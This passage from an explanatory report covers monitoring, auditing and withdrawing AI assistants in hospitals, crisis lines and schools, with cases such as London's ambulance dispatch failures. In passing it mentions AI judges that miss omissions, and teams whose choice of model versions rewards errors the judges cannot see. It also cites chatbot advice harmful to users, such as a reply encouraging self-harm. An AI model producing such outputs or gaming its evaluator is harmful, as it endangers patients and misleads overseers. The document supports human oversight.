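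The formula also assumes that overrides are independent. If alerts came in groups of four about the same patient, and the doctor accepted or dismissed all four together, 200 alerts would give only as much information as 50 independent ones. The limits would then be about 19% and 61%, and a week at 55% would fall within them. Repeat alerts about the same patient are common, so a clinic should count each patient once or set the limits from how much its own override rate has varied from week to week.

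### When overrides fall

An override rate of 25% is also outside the limits, but managers are less likely to investigate it because it looks like success. Staff may be accepting more advice because the advice has improved or because they have stopped checking it, and the override log looks the same either way.

Experts can tell them apart by reviewing a random sample of alerts and deciding which were right. The numbers below are invented, and each column covers 200 alerts.

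| | Before | Better advice | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong alerts | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong alerts that staff overrode | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong alerts that staff followed | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Right alerts that staff overrode | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Staff still catch nearly nine in ten wrong alerts if the advice has improved, but only half if they are checking less. A reviewer who reads 20 alerts a week would know which is true after ten weeks.

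Reviewers should reach their own view before they see the assistant's advice or what the staff member did, since wrong suggestions mislead experts too. The sample should also include people for whom no alert appeared, because otherwise the review cannot find cases the assistant missed. At least two people should judge each case, since even careful reviewers disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The service should keep the reviewers' original ratings as well as the agreed one.

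### AI judges

Experts can't read everything an assistant writes. One supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Many teams now use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria.

AI judges are weakest at spotting omissions, which are also the errors doctors are most likely to miss in a fluent draft. In tests of eight designs, judges detected added or altered content well but barely distinguished a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Prompting them to check for completeness hardly helped. Detection of omissions improved somewhat only when the judge compared each fact in the transcript with the note.

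The judge's verdicts can also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a maternal-health chatbot for India and found that early versions of their judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because those versions marked the chatbot down for expressing uncertainty.

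High agreement with experts isn't necessarily reassuring either. If five notes in 100 are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses every unsafe note. In an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support tool, judges that were asked for a simple pass or fail approved 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

An AI judge is still useful for choosing which cases people should read first, provided that people also read a random sample of the cases it passed. Using its scores to improve the assistant is riskier. If a team keeps whichever version scores highest, it will tend to select for errors that the judge misses, and the scores may keep rising while the notes get worse.

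### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that leads staff to prevent an event will look like a false alarm, which makes accuracy hard to monitor. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors may respond with fluids and a steroid, which keep the blood pressure up.

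Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. Only the other 20 alerts are recorded as correct, so the model's positive predictive value appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although its accuracy has not changed. A manager could easily respond by switching off a tool that was preventing 20 cases of shock per 100 alerts.

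Retraining on this record would make things worse. The new version would assign such patients a 20% risk. If the alert threshold were 30%, it would stop flagging them, doctors would stop treating them early, and the 20 cases would no longer be prevented.

Repeated retraining may instead settle on a score that is accurate but unhelpful. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a person whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. The score might stabilise at 30%, because a score of 30% leads to a milder treatment that leaves the person's risk at 30%. The prediction is then correct, but the person needed more treatment.

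*Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) describes a 2023 Mount Sinai simulation study that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two American institutions. The study found that models can perform worse when they are retrained after use, when a new model is built where another was already in use, or when two run at once. How much worse depends on assumptions about how often staff act and how well treatment works. Vaid, one of the researchers, recommended that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected. These records take little effort to keep from the start but are nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

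The opposite error is harder to notice. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the treatment, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a zero chance for such patients. Its predictions look accurate throughout, even if better equipment could by now have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can do harm while remaining accurate, and finds that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit.

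In schools, acting on a prediction could change the outcome used to check it. If software flags a student as likely to fail, the student may get extra help and pass, or may be moved to an easier class and learn less. AI scribes largely avoid this problem because a reviewer can compare the note with a recording, which the note did not change.

### Withheld alerts and their cost

One remedy is to measure accuracy only among patients who did not receive the treatment, but this is unreliable because doctors chose whom to treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this approach for patients who received standard care and no antibiotics. Patients who had an alert and no treatment probably looked less ill, so accuracy among them is a poor guide to accuracy among the rest. Statistical adjustment can help if the records contain the doctors' reasons,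 but often they don't.

The more reliable remedy is to withhold the alert for a few randomly chosen people, called a hold-out set. Staff treat these people as they would have without the assistant, so the patients' records provide clean data for measuring the model's accuracy and retraining it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Women in the hold-out set would have no score calculated and would receive aspirin according to ordinary good practice. Because ordinary practice targets aspirin less well, some of them would develop pre-eclampsia as a result.

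That harm is greatest when the tool works well, which is also when the record is most misleading. Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example has 200 alerts a week and withholds one in 20. In a year it would withhold 520 alerts, enough to estimate the model's actual positive predictive value to within about four percentage points. But if every 100 alerts prevent 20 cases of shock, the hospital would also allow about 104 preventable cases, which no ethics committee should accept. If every 100 alerts prevented only one case, withholding them would allow about five preventable cases a year, but the record would be only slightly misleading and there would be less need to withhold any alerts.

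Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set, because a score spoiled by careless retraining harms everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total cost of their approach, including harm to the people held out, need grow only with the two-thirds power of the population. If the population were eight times as large, this cost would be about four times as large, while the cost of a score with a lasting bias would be eight times as large. This is a good argument when the population is large and the harms are modest, but it does not help an individual patient who goes into shock.

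Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose the people held out:

- Choosing individuals at random gives the most representative data, but asking for their consent would probably spoil that, so they would not know.
- Choosing whole hospitals or districts means that each doctor can treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where people live.
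- Asking for volunteers respects their choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, and the retrained model may serve under-represented groups badly.

They also say that when a missed intervention could cause serious harm, even willing volunteers may not justify withholding the score.

Hold-out sets seem unsuitable for sepsis, cardiac arrest and suicide alerts that are known to work. They suit lower-stakes predictions, such as who will miss an appointment or fall behind in mathematics. For emergencies, a service can use comparison groups that exist anyway, such as the sites still waiting in a stepped-wedge rollout. Balcarcel and colleagues note that randomised comparisons are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A cheaper check is for experts to read the record only up to the moment of the alert and judge whether the alert was reasonable. This prevents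 later treatment from distorting their judgement, which is still an opinion rather than a measured outcome.

Recording how often staff follow the alerts also helps to explain an apparent fall in the model's accuracy. If staff nearly always follow them, the cause may be that treatment is preventing the outcomes the model predicted. If staff nearly always ignore them, the fall is more likely to come from a real fault.

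### Changes made by the vendor

A supplier can change an assistant without anyone in the service doing anything, as happened with Tessa. The supplier may also rent its language model from another company, which can change the model while the product's name stays the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend treating such an update to an AI judge as a new version, and the same reasoning applies to the assistant.

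The service needs to record the model version, instructions, alert threshold and input data used for each output. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing such records by replaying a logged case and checking that the software makes the same decision. Language models may not pass this test, so the service should store their outputs too, because otherwise nobody will be able to establish later what the doctor saw.

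The supplier's contract should require advance notice of changes to the assistant. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main American hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends a channel for suppliers to tell whoever monitors the tool about updates that may need an unplanned check. It also advises hospitals to decide, before they buy a tool, who will be responsible for monitoring it.

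An update meant as an improvement still needs testing. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a second judge from a different family of models. The same instructions also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

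A hospital can keep a set of its own past cases with agreed answers and run the old and new versions of the assistant on them. Clinicians who don't know which version wrote which output then compare the two. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that the cases must stay sealed, because once a team adjusts the software in response to the results, the set is no longer an independent test. For a small, low-risk change, this comparison and a closely watched release may be enough. A broad change that would be hard to reverse needs a new evaluation in live work, with the conditions for rollback written down beforehand.

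In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote the scheme into law in 2022.

This avoids a long wait for each improvement, but it covers only software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. That generally excludes note-writing tools and entirely excludes school tutors. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, discussing the FDA's earlier plans to let developers update models without fresh approval, warned that bias from retraining could go undetected. In a good plan, the manufacturer would explain how it will prevent this. A hospital also can't tell from the regulator's agreement to a change whether or when the manufacturer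 has made it.

### Reporting errors

Rare faults may never show up on one hospital's chart, but reports from many hospitals can reveal them. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has run a free and confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it extended the network to AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues hazard warnings to manufacturers, providers and regulators where needed.

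ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed to be wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The 35% may be the most important result, because it is these respondents' job to know about such errors. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the survey was small and nobody counted the outputs the respondents' organisations had produced.

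Staff are likely to leave many errors unreported. ECRI's ten main patient-safety concerns for 2026 include failure to recognise and report harm, and a culture of blame. AI drafts give staff another reason not to report errors, because a doctor who reports that an AI scribe invented a symptom also has to admit signing the note. Managers should tell staff that they are looking for faults in the tool and in the time allowed for checking, and should thank people for reporting errors they caught.

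The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals report AI errors through their existing incident systems and share them, without names, with an independent organisation. Their examples are unsafe recommendations, a sharp decline in performance after an update, and biased output. Reports should include the software version and the stored output. Reports may rise because staff have begun to trust the reporting system, even if the assistant hasn't got worse.

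### Legal and accreditation duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI as well as on those that make it. User organisations will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents.

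None of this binds hospitals or schools yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, they were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the stand-alone uses, and FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* lists medical devices among the products. Software that sorts emergency calls is also a stand-alone use. Many assistants may fall outside both groups, including a scribe that only drafts notes, or a tutor that doesn't grade students or decide what level they are taught at.

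American hospitals have guidance but no equivalent general law. The Joint Commission and CHAI published guidance on 17 September 2025 that is voluntary for now, though National Law Review expects it to influence later accreditation. It advises hospitals to judge a tool's risk by how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly, and to check riskier tools more often. It also advises them to test for bias on their own patients, report errors to their leaders and suppliers, and keep their boards informed. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes more detailed playbooks that CHAI wrote with more than 100 healthcare organisations.

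The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn it in July. The certificate covers the organisation's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but does not validate any AI product.

Okunola notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. Hospitals can therefore choose methods that suit each tool, but they can also meet the guidance with a dashboard nobody reads. An inspector could check whether staff act on the monitoring by asking when it last raised an alarm, who investigated it and what they changed.

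## Withdrawing an assistant safely

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, somebody has to turn the assistant off, and the service has to keep running without it. Rollback means returning all or part of the service to an earlier version of the tool or to the fallback, the staffed and practised way of working without the assistant. Rollback and the fallback both need preparation, because staff have little time during a failure to work out who may stop the tool or where the paper forms are.

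### A written rollback plan

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that a hospital set safety thresholds before launch, decide how to pause or disable the tool if results cross one, and prepare a substitute workflow. The paper draws on a workshop and discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators. A crisis line or school needs the same preparations. The triggers below are examples, and each service would choose its own.

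| Trigger | First response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A suggested reply encourages self-harm | Switch off suggestions on the whole line | Shift supervisor |
| Sepsis alerts stop because a data feed has broken | Tell the wards and return to manual checks | Nurse in charge |
| Three of the week's 50 sampled notes contain a dangerous error | Go back to the previous version | Clinician responsible for the tool |
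| The supplier changes the model without notice | Hide the output and run the tool silently | Engineer responsible for the tool |
| The override rate leaves its usual limits | Keep the tool on and investigate within three days | Clinician responsible for the tool |

At least one person on every shift should be able to stop the tool without asking anyone. If the fallback can cope, a mistaken pause usually means a few hours of slower work, while a fault left in place until a committee meets on Monday can affect everyone who comes in over the weekend. Turning the tool back on is less urgent, so that decision can require a second person's agreement. Joyce and colleagues also advise that the team overseeing a tool should, if possible, have no members in common with the team running it, and that hospitals reassign these duties when people change jobs. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding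 Missteps* (2026) states that governance must include the ability to say no.

Organizations often don't need to shut down an assistant completely. A hospital could turn off an AI scribe only at the clinic where it transcribes patients' speech incorrectly, or keep the scribe but stop it from expanding abbreviations. Going back to an earlier version works only if that version still exists, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available.

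Staff need to know at once that the tool is off, and the screen should show it. Otherwise, a disabled sepsis alert looks the same as a working one that has detected no sepsis. The danger is greatest where staff have learned to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done.

The service then has to find the people the fault already affected. If it recorded which version produced each output, it can list the outputs to check. Suppose a faulty AI scribe wrote 2,000 notes over two weeks and put a dangerous error in 2% of them. About 40 patients would have a wrong note, and reading all 2,000 notes at three minutes each would take 100 hours. Searching for the drug names or phrases involved could shorten this considerably, and reviewers should start with patients who are about to receive treatment.

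Finally, the plan should require engineers to find the cause of the fault and test the repair on the cases that failed before the assistant returns. The assistant can then run for a while without showing staff its output, and come back at one site first. Staff shouldn't restart the assistant just because the fault has stopped if nobody has found the cause.

### London's ambulances in 1992

The London Ambulance Service (LAS) had to abandon new dispatch software twice in ten days. The official account is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The software predates today's AI assistants, but like some of them, it proposed which ambulance to send.

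For months, staff had run the system partly by hand, taking calls on the computer and printing each one. London was split into three divisions, each with an allocator who worked alongside a radio operator and a dispatcher. These teams could correct a vehicle's status themselves and override the system's poor suggestions.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers at the London Ambulance Service changed nearly everything at once. Staff lost their paper backup and sat in a rearranged room, apart from the colleagues they had solved problems with before. They covered London as a single area and could send only the ambulances the computer proposed. The service knew of 81 unresolved faults, including two in a category defined as preventing the system from working in live operation until fixed.

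The software needed near-perfect information about every ambulance's location and status, which it had never had, and staff could no longer easily make up for the gaps. It sent several ambulances to one incident or passed over the nearest ambulance, and it produced warning messages faster than staff could deal with them. The growing lists slowed the computer. People still waiting rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes. At one point staff cleared the queue of warnings to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

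Neither 26 nor 27 October was exceptionally busy. The inquiry team concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on those days, and that overall "the system did what it had been designed to do".

On the afternoon of 27 October, LAS returned to the part-manual method and put more people on the phones. It stopped using automatic allocation but kept computerised call-taking, which staff found mostly reliable. This worked reasonably well for a week, probably in part because staff had worked that way until two days before the rollback.

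Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, the supplier's programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance, until none was left. The rollback had changed how staff worked but left the faulty code running.

A second server should have taken over. But the supplier had designed the automatic changeover for the paperless system and never set it up for the version with printers, which everyone had regarded as temporary. Nobody had tested what would happen if the main server failed. LAS had therefore rolled back to a version with no working backup. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, then switched to paper, radio and telephone. There was little disruption because few people call at that hour.

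Some newspapers and broadcasters linked deaths to the breakdown. The inquiry team wrote that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. The delays may still have harmed patients, since coroners examine deaths and would not see a patient who survived with worse injuries. The chairman of the LAS board resigned when the inquiry reported, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

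### One fallback, two nights

The same service had a much better fallback 24 years later, but it still wasn't enough on the busiest night of the year. The London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes how the dispatch system became unusable at about half past midnight. An upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database from clearing out deleted material properly, and under heavy load, trying to manage that material used up all the computer's resources. As in 1992, the cause was an old change whose effect had built up slowly, so checking what had changed that day would not have revealed it.

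London Ambulance Service (LAS) staff trained regularly on a paper system that used the same triage questions on cards. But paper was much slower, and LAS regularly gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 to 800 on a typical night. Neighbouring ambulance services could give only limited help because they were busy too. Other agencies answered 494 calls. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but staff then had to enter the paper records while taking new calls, and full recovery took another four hours. One patient who died may have had treatment delayed, and an inquest was still pending when the review appeared.

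In April 2017, LAS switched to paper for a planned upgrade, this time overnight when calls were few. Tests showed the upgrade had not fully worked, so engineers restored the previous stable version, and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. LAS measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances.

A successful drill on a quiet night is little evidence of how staff will cope on a busy one. Eight of the ten unplanned outages at LAS between December 2013 and November 2016 caused no reported impact or significant concern. After the New Year's Day outage, reviewers recommended about five planned outages every two years, so that each of the five shifts would get practice. They also recommended refresher training for ambulance crews, cards listing the minimum information to write down, and supervisors who check the paper forms as staff fill them in.

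One small repair was to copy the paper form's number into the computer record, which stops staff from later attaching a call to the wrong incident. Matching records is also risky in anatomic pathology. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, based on the views of experts in western Austria, recommends planning the matching in advance and making someone explicitly responsible for deciding whether to stop or restart.

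### What outages do to care

Studies of record-system outages are the best evidence on what happens when staff suddenly have to work without software they rely on. They can't show how many people would suffer if a hospital turned off its AI scribe, because losing a whole record system is much worse than losing one assistant.

The most serious cases are cyberattacks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies. In one, by Neprash and colleagues, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% while American hospitals' systems were down after ransomware attacks. Attacks can also harm patients at neighbouring hospitals. During one attack, the share of cardiac arrest patients at these hospitals who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%, though these percentages probably come from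 small numbers of patients. The review included only studies that reported effects on care, so it can't show how often an outage does no harm.

Outages can also have less dramatic effects. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room than other patients and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

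The closest parallel to losing an assistant is probably a hospital losing one source of information while keeping its staff and buildings. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff at an English teaching hospital after its electronic pathology system failed for three weeks. The laboratory normally processed about 2,000 samples a day, more than the paper service could handle. The hospital had no agreed crisis plan and at first underestimated how long the failure would last, so it was slow to bring in the extra staff who later relieved much of the pressure.

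Senior doctors were mostly untroubled by the loss of routine blood results, and some welcomed a return to clinical judgement. Junior doctors struggled, and described giving fluids to patients who may not have needed them, because they couldn't check whether an abnormal result was normal for that patient. Nobody compared the two groups' decisions, so the senior doctors' confidence doesn't prove that their patients did equally well. The hospital's review found no harm, but it relied on incident reports, which staff may not stop to file in a crisis. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a similar finding from a trauma centre, where trainees who were good with digital systems found manual ones hard and senior surgeons had to teach them. If staff have to fall back on unaided skill when an assistant is withdrawn, those who have always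 worked with it may struggle most.

Some preparations did help. Surgeons at the English hospital had a flow chart that showed which operations could go ahead, and they scheduled later operations for patients who might need blood, to leave time to find it. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its information system for 90 minutes at 2 a.m. The hospital had warned every department and set up separate programs for looking up records and writing urgent prescriptions. Staff issued 22 prescriptions and orders, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* describes a more permanent version, a read-only copy of the records that clinicians can open on a phone when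 the main network is down. A hospital that turns off a risk score could similarly print the last list of high-risk patients.

An outage procedure helps only if staff know it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*, researchers found 76 safety reports that explicitly involved an outage. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the outage procedure or there was none. Outages that go smoothly produce no safety report, so these procedures probably fail less often than that.

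### How many staff the fallback needs

Withdrawing an assistant can itself cause harm if the service has come to depend on the assistant's speed. Suppose a crisis line has ten counsellors, and each conversation takes 15 minutes with the assistant's help and 20 minutes without it. Withdrawing the assistant cuts the line's capacity from 40 conversations an hour to 30. If 36 people contact the line every hour, the queue then grows by six an hour. After four hours, 24 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 48 minutes.

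Once the assistant is back on, the counsellors can handle four more people an hour than arrive, so a queue of 24 takes six hours to clear. Similarly, London's fault in 2017 lasted 90 minutes, but the recovery took much longer.

If λ people arrive per hour and each takes *t* hours of a staff member's time, the service needs at least

$$N = \lambda t$$

staff to keep up. With the assistant this is 36 × 0.25 = 9, and without it 36 × 0.33 = 12. A manager who looks only at the first figure will conclude that the line has one counsellor too many. If the line cuts that job, nine counsellors can just keep up while the assistant works. Without it they handle 27 conversations an hour, so 36 people are waiting after four hours. When the assistant comes back, the counsellors have no spare capacity, and the queue will remain until fewer people make contact.

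Staff cuts should leave enough people to run the service without the assistant. The staff on duty, plus those who can join them quickly, should number at least λ*t*, where *t* is the time the work takes without the assistant. In this example, the line needs 12 people available, even if only nine or ten normally answer. Supervisors and trainers could make up the difference, provided they still practise. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because a service with no slack builds up a queue whenever several people arrive together.

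The estimate of how long conversations take without the assistant also has to be current, because staff who rarely work unaided may lose skill and become slower. If unaided conversations come to take 24 minutes, the line needs 14.4 counsellors, or 15 in practice. A service can measure the current unaided time by turning the assistant off for an hour or two on different shifts, with extra staff standing by.

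A service can also postpone help for people who can safely wait. If eight of the 36 could wait until the next day, the ten counsellors could handle the other 28. The English hospital did this when it accepted only urgent blood tests. Postponement works for an afternoon but becomes harder as the days pass, because the postponed work still has to be done. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, outages after successful cyberattacks on hospitals last more than 24 days on average. Repairing and retesting an AI model could easily take as long.

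Neighbouring services may be less able to help than plans assume, because they may lose the same software at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reported disruptions at 759 American hospitals, although many of the affected services were not clearly clinical. Crisis lines that rent the same language model could also lose their assistants at the same time.

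### What switching off does not undo

Turning off an assistant doesn't correct the errors it has already put in records. If an AI scribe listed an allergy the patient doesn't have, the allergy stays in the signed note, in the referral letter that quoted it, and perhaps in another hospital's summary. Correcting the note doesn't change the other documents, so staff also have to tell everyone who received the information that it was wrong.

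Staff relearn lost skills slowly, if at all, and those who were dismissed may have found other jobs. NEDA was already closing its helpline when it withdrew Tessa. A service that is about to replace people with an assistant should keep enough staff to take the work back until the assistant has worked through the service's busiest season. A few extra months' pay is a small cost compared with having no fallback.

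Information that a supplier has already received is hard to get back, especially if the company collapses, as the maker of the Los Angeles schools' chatbot did. The contract can require the supplier to delete the information, but a collapsed company may have no staff left to do it.

Staff trust may take the longest to repair. By October 1992, London's ambulance staff had seen so many faults that they "expected the system to fail rather than willing it to succeed", the inquiry team wrote. The team still thought computer dispatch was a good idea, but estimated that a full system would take up to four years. After a bad withdrawal, staff may reject a later assistant that works. Telling them plainly what went wrong should help, and gives them a reason to report the next fault.

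### Recent withdrawals

Some hospitals now plan how to withdraw an AI tool before they turn it on. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, attributes this account to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other technology leaders. Such planning is sensible, but providing a switch is easier than running the service once the tool is off. The English pathology outage would have been no easier to manage if it had been started deliberately.

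*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) describes a tool that Nebraska Medicine stopped at the pilot stage. The tool was for the hospital's cancer registry, a database of cancer cases, and its accuracy never got much above 80%. If about one entry in five is wrong and nobody knows which, staff have to check every entry. Ending the tool probably caused little disruption, since it was still in a pilot and worked away from patients.

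Tools can also fail without doing anything dangerous. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that health systems are dropping AI products because patients ignored them or because Epic made them redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras at Renown meant to help with patient falls. These cases are probably a biased sample, because a chief information officer can more easily admit to buying a tool nobody used than to keeping one that hurt a patient.

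### Stopping too late

Organisations often keep a failing tool because of what they have already spent on it. Suppose a hospital has paid $600,000 for a scribe that saves its doctors no time. That money is gone either way, so the decision should depend only on what the scribe will do and cost from now on. If the contract commits the hospital to two more years of fees, withdrawing the scribe won't save those fees, but it will save the time doctors spend correcting drafts. Managers may still feel that paying for an unused product is harder to explain than paying for a used one. A clause that suspends payment while the tool is off for safety reasons would remove some of the pressure to keep using it.

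London's managers also acted out of what the inquiry team called "fear of failure". The team described a culture in which senior managers were under constant pressure to succeed and staff felt they could not challenge deadlines. The board accepted the project leaders' repeated assurances that they were fixing the problems, and never commissioned a full independent review. Managers constantly blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the system, but the inquiry team found no direct evidence of this and thought it was at most one of many causes.

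Sometimes nobody is responsible for deciding whether to withdraw an assistant. The engineers think it is a clinical matter, the clinicians think it is up to the engineers, and the manager who bought the software has left. Joyce and colleagues say that in practice, often nobody is clearly accountable for an individual tool. A fixed review date helps, particularly if the tool shuts off on that date unless a named person approves another year of use. That rule suits a scribe or a tutor but would be reckless for a dispatch system, where an unsigned form could leave callers waiting.

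### Stopping too early

A single vivid error can also lead a hospital to withdraw a tool that helps more people than it harms. Suppose a warning system prevents ten serious injuries a year and causes two. Turning it off for three months would avoid about 0.5 injuries but allow about 2.5 that the system would have prevented. Staff will hear about the patients it injured but can't identify the ones it protected. This argument against a long pause depends on good evidence that the tool helps, which few assistants have. If a trial has found no clear benefit to patients, as with AI Consult, a long pause may do them little harm.

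Setting withdrawal criteria in advance can keep a team from reacting to chance variation in errors. Suppose reviewers read 50 notes a week, and 1% of notes normally contain a dangerous error. They would find at least one in about two weeks out of five, so a rule to stop after any error would soon shut down the tool. A rule to stop after three or more in a week would be triggered by chance in only about one week in 72. If the error rate then rose to 5%, this second rule would catch the change after about two weeks on average. A service that can't accept that delay should review more notes each week.

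The rule of three is wrong for an error that shows a basic safeguard is missing. One message that encourages a caller to harm themselves is enough reason to stop the tool, because the next could arrive within minutes. The stop should be a pause with a date for the next decision, so that it doesn't become a permanent withdrawal that nobody chose.

Written criteria make it harder to keep using a tool out of pride or drop it out of panic, but a team can still rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Someone outside the team that runs the tool should have to approve any change, with the reason on record. The criteria will also miss some problems. Few people would have thought to include Tessa's advice to buy skin calipers, so the person on shift needs authority to stop the tool for reasons the criteria don't cover.
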